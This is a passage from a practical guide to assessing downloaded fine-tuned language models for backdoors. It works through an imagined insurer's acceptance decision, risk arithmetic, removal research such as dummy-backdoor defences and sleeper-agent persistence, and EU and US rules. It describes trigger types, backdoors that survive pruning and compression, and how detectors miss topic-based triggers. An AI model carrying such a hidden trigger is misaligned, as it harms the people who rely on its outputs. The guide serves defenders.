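A model from the riskiest source that tests clean is about as likely to have a backdoor as a model from the safest source that sets off an alarm. Nobody knows a particular model's starting risk, so the tester has to estimate it. A new account, undisclosed training data and an unexplained program among the files are all reasons for a higher estimate. Repeating the calculation with several estimates shows whether the decision changes.

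An organisation does not need to believe that a model is probably backdoored before rejecting it. Ignoring other considerations, rejection makes sense when:

probability of a backdoor × loss if someone uses it > cost of replacing the model

With a possible loss of €1 million and a replacement cost of €20,000, the threshold is a 2% risk. After an alarm, the risk for a model from the safest source is just below this threshold, while the risk for a model that started at 1% is far above it.

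A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model with a 10% starting risk passes two detectors, each with the error rates above. If their errors are independent, the risk falls to 0.12%. If both miss the same backdoors, perhaps because both look only for fixed phrases, the risk stays at about 1.2%, the same as after one detector. Shared false alarms are a similar problem. For a model with a 0.1% starting risk, two alarms raise the risk to about 24% if the errors are independent, but only to 1.8% if both detectors react to the same harmless feature.

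### An acceptance record from start to finish

In this imagined example, a motor insurer wants to use a fine-tuned model it has downloaded to sort claims into fast payment, ordinary review and fraud investigation. The base model is well known, but the insurer knows nothing about the account that published the fine-tuned version. Under the original plan, the insurer would pay up to €2,000 on a claim labelled for fast payment without a person looking at it.

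The record begins with the model's exact version and file hashes, its purpose and what it can reach. The insurer estimates a starting backdoor risk of 1%, a possible loss of €1 million and a replacement cost of €20,000. It then sets the limits and runs the tests:

| Test | Limit | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Hashes match, with no malicious code or unexplained network attempts | Met, after conversion of one pickle | Continue |
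| Test data | At most 5% wrong labels | 6 wrong in 400 (interval 0.7–3.2%) | Correct them and continue |
| Overall accuracy | At least 90% | 1,128 of 1,200, or 94% (92.5–95.2%) | Pass |
| Accuracy by language | At least 90% in each | 123 of 150 Polish claims, or 82% (75–87%); other languages pass | Restrict |
| Hostile inputs | At most 5% of suspicious claims reach fast payment within five attempts | 14 of 60, or 23% (14–35%) | Restrict |
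| Consistency | Changing the claimant's name moves the fraud-investigation rate by at most 1 point | 0.3 points (−0.3 to 0.9) | Pass |
| Hidden triggers | No confirmed trigger and no unexplained alarm | A scanner flagged the name of a repair garage, but adding it to 300 suspicious claims moved none to fast payment | Restrict |

Before testing, the insurer had decided to reject the model if it found malicious code, overall accuracy below 90% or a confirmed trigger. If the garage's name had reliably moved suspicious claims to fast payment, the insurer would have rejected the model despite its 94% accuracy.

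The scanner's alarm has no clear explanation. The garage may simply appear often in the training claims, or its name may be part of a trigger that needs a second condition. If the scanner has the error rates used above, the alarm raises the estimated risk from 1% to about 15%. The 300 trials should lower that figure, but the insurer cannot tell by how much, so it keeps 15%.

With automatic payments, the expected loss would be about €150,000, far more than a replacement would cost. The insurer estimates that having staff approve every payment would cut the possible loss to €100,000. The expected loss would then be about €15,000, slightly less than the cost of a replacement, so restricted use is defensible. These estimates are rough and the margin is small, so the insurer sets a time limit on the restricted use.

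The decision allows the model to be used for six months to suggest the order in which staff handle claims. The model cannot release money or connect to the network, and Polish claims go directly to staff. The record lists photographs and very long claims as untested. It also states that the trigger search found a practice backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase but missed one triggered by a topic.

Three people sign the decision. The lead tester confirms that the results are complete, including the failures. The security manager confirms that the restrictions work. The head of claims, whose department would bear the loss, accepts the remaining risk. The project leader cannot approve the model alone, and any signatory who disagrees can have the objection recorded.

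### Options after a doubtful result

The insurer could look for another model. In the small survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of participants' organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. A replacement needs the same tests. The insurer should also check which models and datasets it was made from, because another fine-tune descended from the same suspect model could contain the same backdoor.

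The insurer could also download the base model from its original publisher and fine-tune it on past claims. This removes the unknown account from the supply chain, but any fault in the base model remains. The model can also learn the mistakes of the staff who handled those claims, so the insurer would need to check the data before training.

Limited permissions can protect against faults that no test has found. Monitoring only a sample is less dependable. Suppose the insurer had kept automatic payments and checked a random 5% of them. The chance of catching at least one of 20 fraudulent payments would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance would reach 95% only after 59 fraudulent payments, which at €2,000 each would already have cost €118,000. Having staff approve every payment takes more of their time but avoids that delay in detection.

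The remaining option is to keep the model and try to remove the suspected behaviour.

### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training. Newer methods do better in experiments.

One defence starts by planting a second backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first train the suspect model to misbehave when its input contains a trigger they have chosen, then train it to behave properly when that trigger is present. They hope the second round of training also disables the attacker's backdoor, because different triggers for the same behaviour seem to change a model's internal activity in similar ways.

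The researchers tested this on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the attack success rates were:

| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning (setting small weights to zero) | 75% | 92% | 71% |
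| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR succeeded against the random string but also lowered the model's score for helpful answers from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left that score roughly unchanged in Llama but lowered it from about 4.6 to 4.1 in a Mistral model.

Pruning and compression hardly affected the backdoors in this experiment. These results are a reason for caution about the joint government guidance, in which the Australian Signals Directorate lists pruning, compression and fine-tuning as effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. The agencies say these techniques can disrupt malware hidden in the weights and reduce some poisoning attacks.

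The 1% in the table is one success in 99 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 5.5%. The researchers also had to know what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a real backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test attackers who had prepared for the method.

Bouger and colleagues studied how removing one backdoor affects others, using six models and eight backdoors, including ones that changed the output's language, tone or use of capital letters. To remove a backdoor, they continued training on ordinary text in which its trigger sometimes appeared but nothing unusual followed. In the larger Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also disabled the one that switched to French. Training on the same kind of text without triggers disabled neither backdoor.

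Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when other kinds were removed. Each of the eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. The results may not apply to a trigger based on a topic or a writing style.

Someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot measure whether removal has worked. Both teams could measure this because they had planted the backdoors themselves. The insurer could plant and remove a dummy backdoor that leads to fast payment, but afterwards it could test only its own trigger. Reese and colleagues think that removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders cannot be certain a treated model is clean. Removal is therefore a poor reason to lift restrictions. The treated model is also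 a new version, so it needs testing again.

### When to test again

An approval applies to one version, in one set-up, for one use. These changes call for new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version | All of them, starting with intake |
| Further fine-tuning or a new adapter | Data checks, subgroups, hostile inputs and the search for triggers |
| Compression | Borderline cases, subgroups, hostile inputs and the search for triggers, since some backdoors appear only after compression |
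| New host | Stored inputs, compared with the earlier answers |
| New user group or purpose | Subgroups and consistency on the new cases, after a review of the limits |
| New tools or permissions | Hostile inputs and the search for triggers, with the new tools connected |
| New detection method | The search for triggers, on a stored copy of the approved version |

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing periodically, keeping a register of model versions that have passed verification and testing, and checking each new version before use.

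For each version, the register should list the file hashes, permitted uses, restrictions, expiry date and the systems that run it. If someone later finds a backdoor in the insurer's fine-tune, the register will show where to switch the model off. The insurer should also keep the files and test inputs, because the publisher may delete the model before a better detector becomes available. For a hosted service, the register should list the dates for rerunning stored inputs.

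### What the rules require in December 2026

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is the best-known general guide in the United States. It is voluntary and groups the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Organisations that follow it should have policies for third-party risks, prepare for failures in high-risk outside components, and monitor the pretrained models they build on. The framework does not set accuracy limits or specify which backdoor detector to use.

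The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties for component suppliers start at different times. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, have had duties since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must give developers who build on their models information about the intended tasks, technical design, integration and data. The Commission has been able to fine these makers since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, makers have until August 2027 to comply.

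This requirement has large exceptions. Makers of free, open-source models do not have to supply this documentation if the weights and design are public, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a maker's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. The account that published the insurer's fine-tune probably used far less, so it may not owe the insurer any documentation.

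The Act sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment. The provider, meaning the company responsible for such a system, must have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex than the roles defined in the Act.

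These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also made suppliers and providers liable to fines for breaching them.

Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt from the written agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages exempt suppliers to publish model cards and data sheets. An organisation that downloads a general-purpose model from an anonymous account may have nobody to sign the agreement with, so it should resolve this before building a high-risk system on the model.

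A user can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing an existing system's purpose. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 25* then requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

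Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk uses, but does not mention sorting motor claims. The insurer's lawyers should still check the full list. If the insurer later used the model to price health cover, it could become the provider of a high-risk system, which is another reason to make a new decision whenever the model's purpose changes.

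### What a small organisation should do first

Few small organisations can afford every test, and some tests are not worth their cost. Suppose an organisation replaces every model that the imagined detector flags, with the same €1 million loss and €20,000 replacement cost. At a starting risk of 0.1%, the scan prevents an average loss of 0.1% × 90% × €1 million, or €900. It also flags about 5.1% of models, so replacements cost an average of about €1,020 per model scanned. The organisation would lose money even if the scan were free. At a starting risk of 1%, the scan prevents an average loss of €9,000, and replacements cost an average of about €1,170.

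A small organisation can reduce its risk more cheaply by choosing an established publisher and restricting what the component can do. It should then confirm the publisher's account name, pin the version, read the file list and load the model without credentials or network access. Next, it should test the model on a few hundred of its own cases, with extra cases from any group that a mistake would harm most. If outsiders can send text to the model, the organisation should also test it with hostile inputs. Searching for hidden triggers can wait unless the source is doubtful or the possible loss is large. If the organisation cannot afford the tests that a use requires, it should choose a less risky use.

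Organisations would pay less for expensive tests if they shared the work. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside data and models, and recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before critical use. If 300 organisations use the same file and split the cost of a €30,000 trigger search, each would pay €100. The results would apply to every copy with the same hash. A shared laboratory could also maintain the clean and backdoored reference models that many detectors need.

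Each organisation would still have to test the model on its own cases and decide what the model may do. If they all relied on one laboratory, they would all miss the problems it missed, and an attacker who knew its methods could design a backdoor to pass its tests. For widely used models, it would be safer to have at least two laboratories test the same files with different methods and publish what they did not test.
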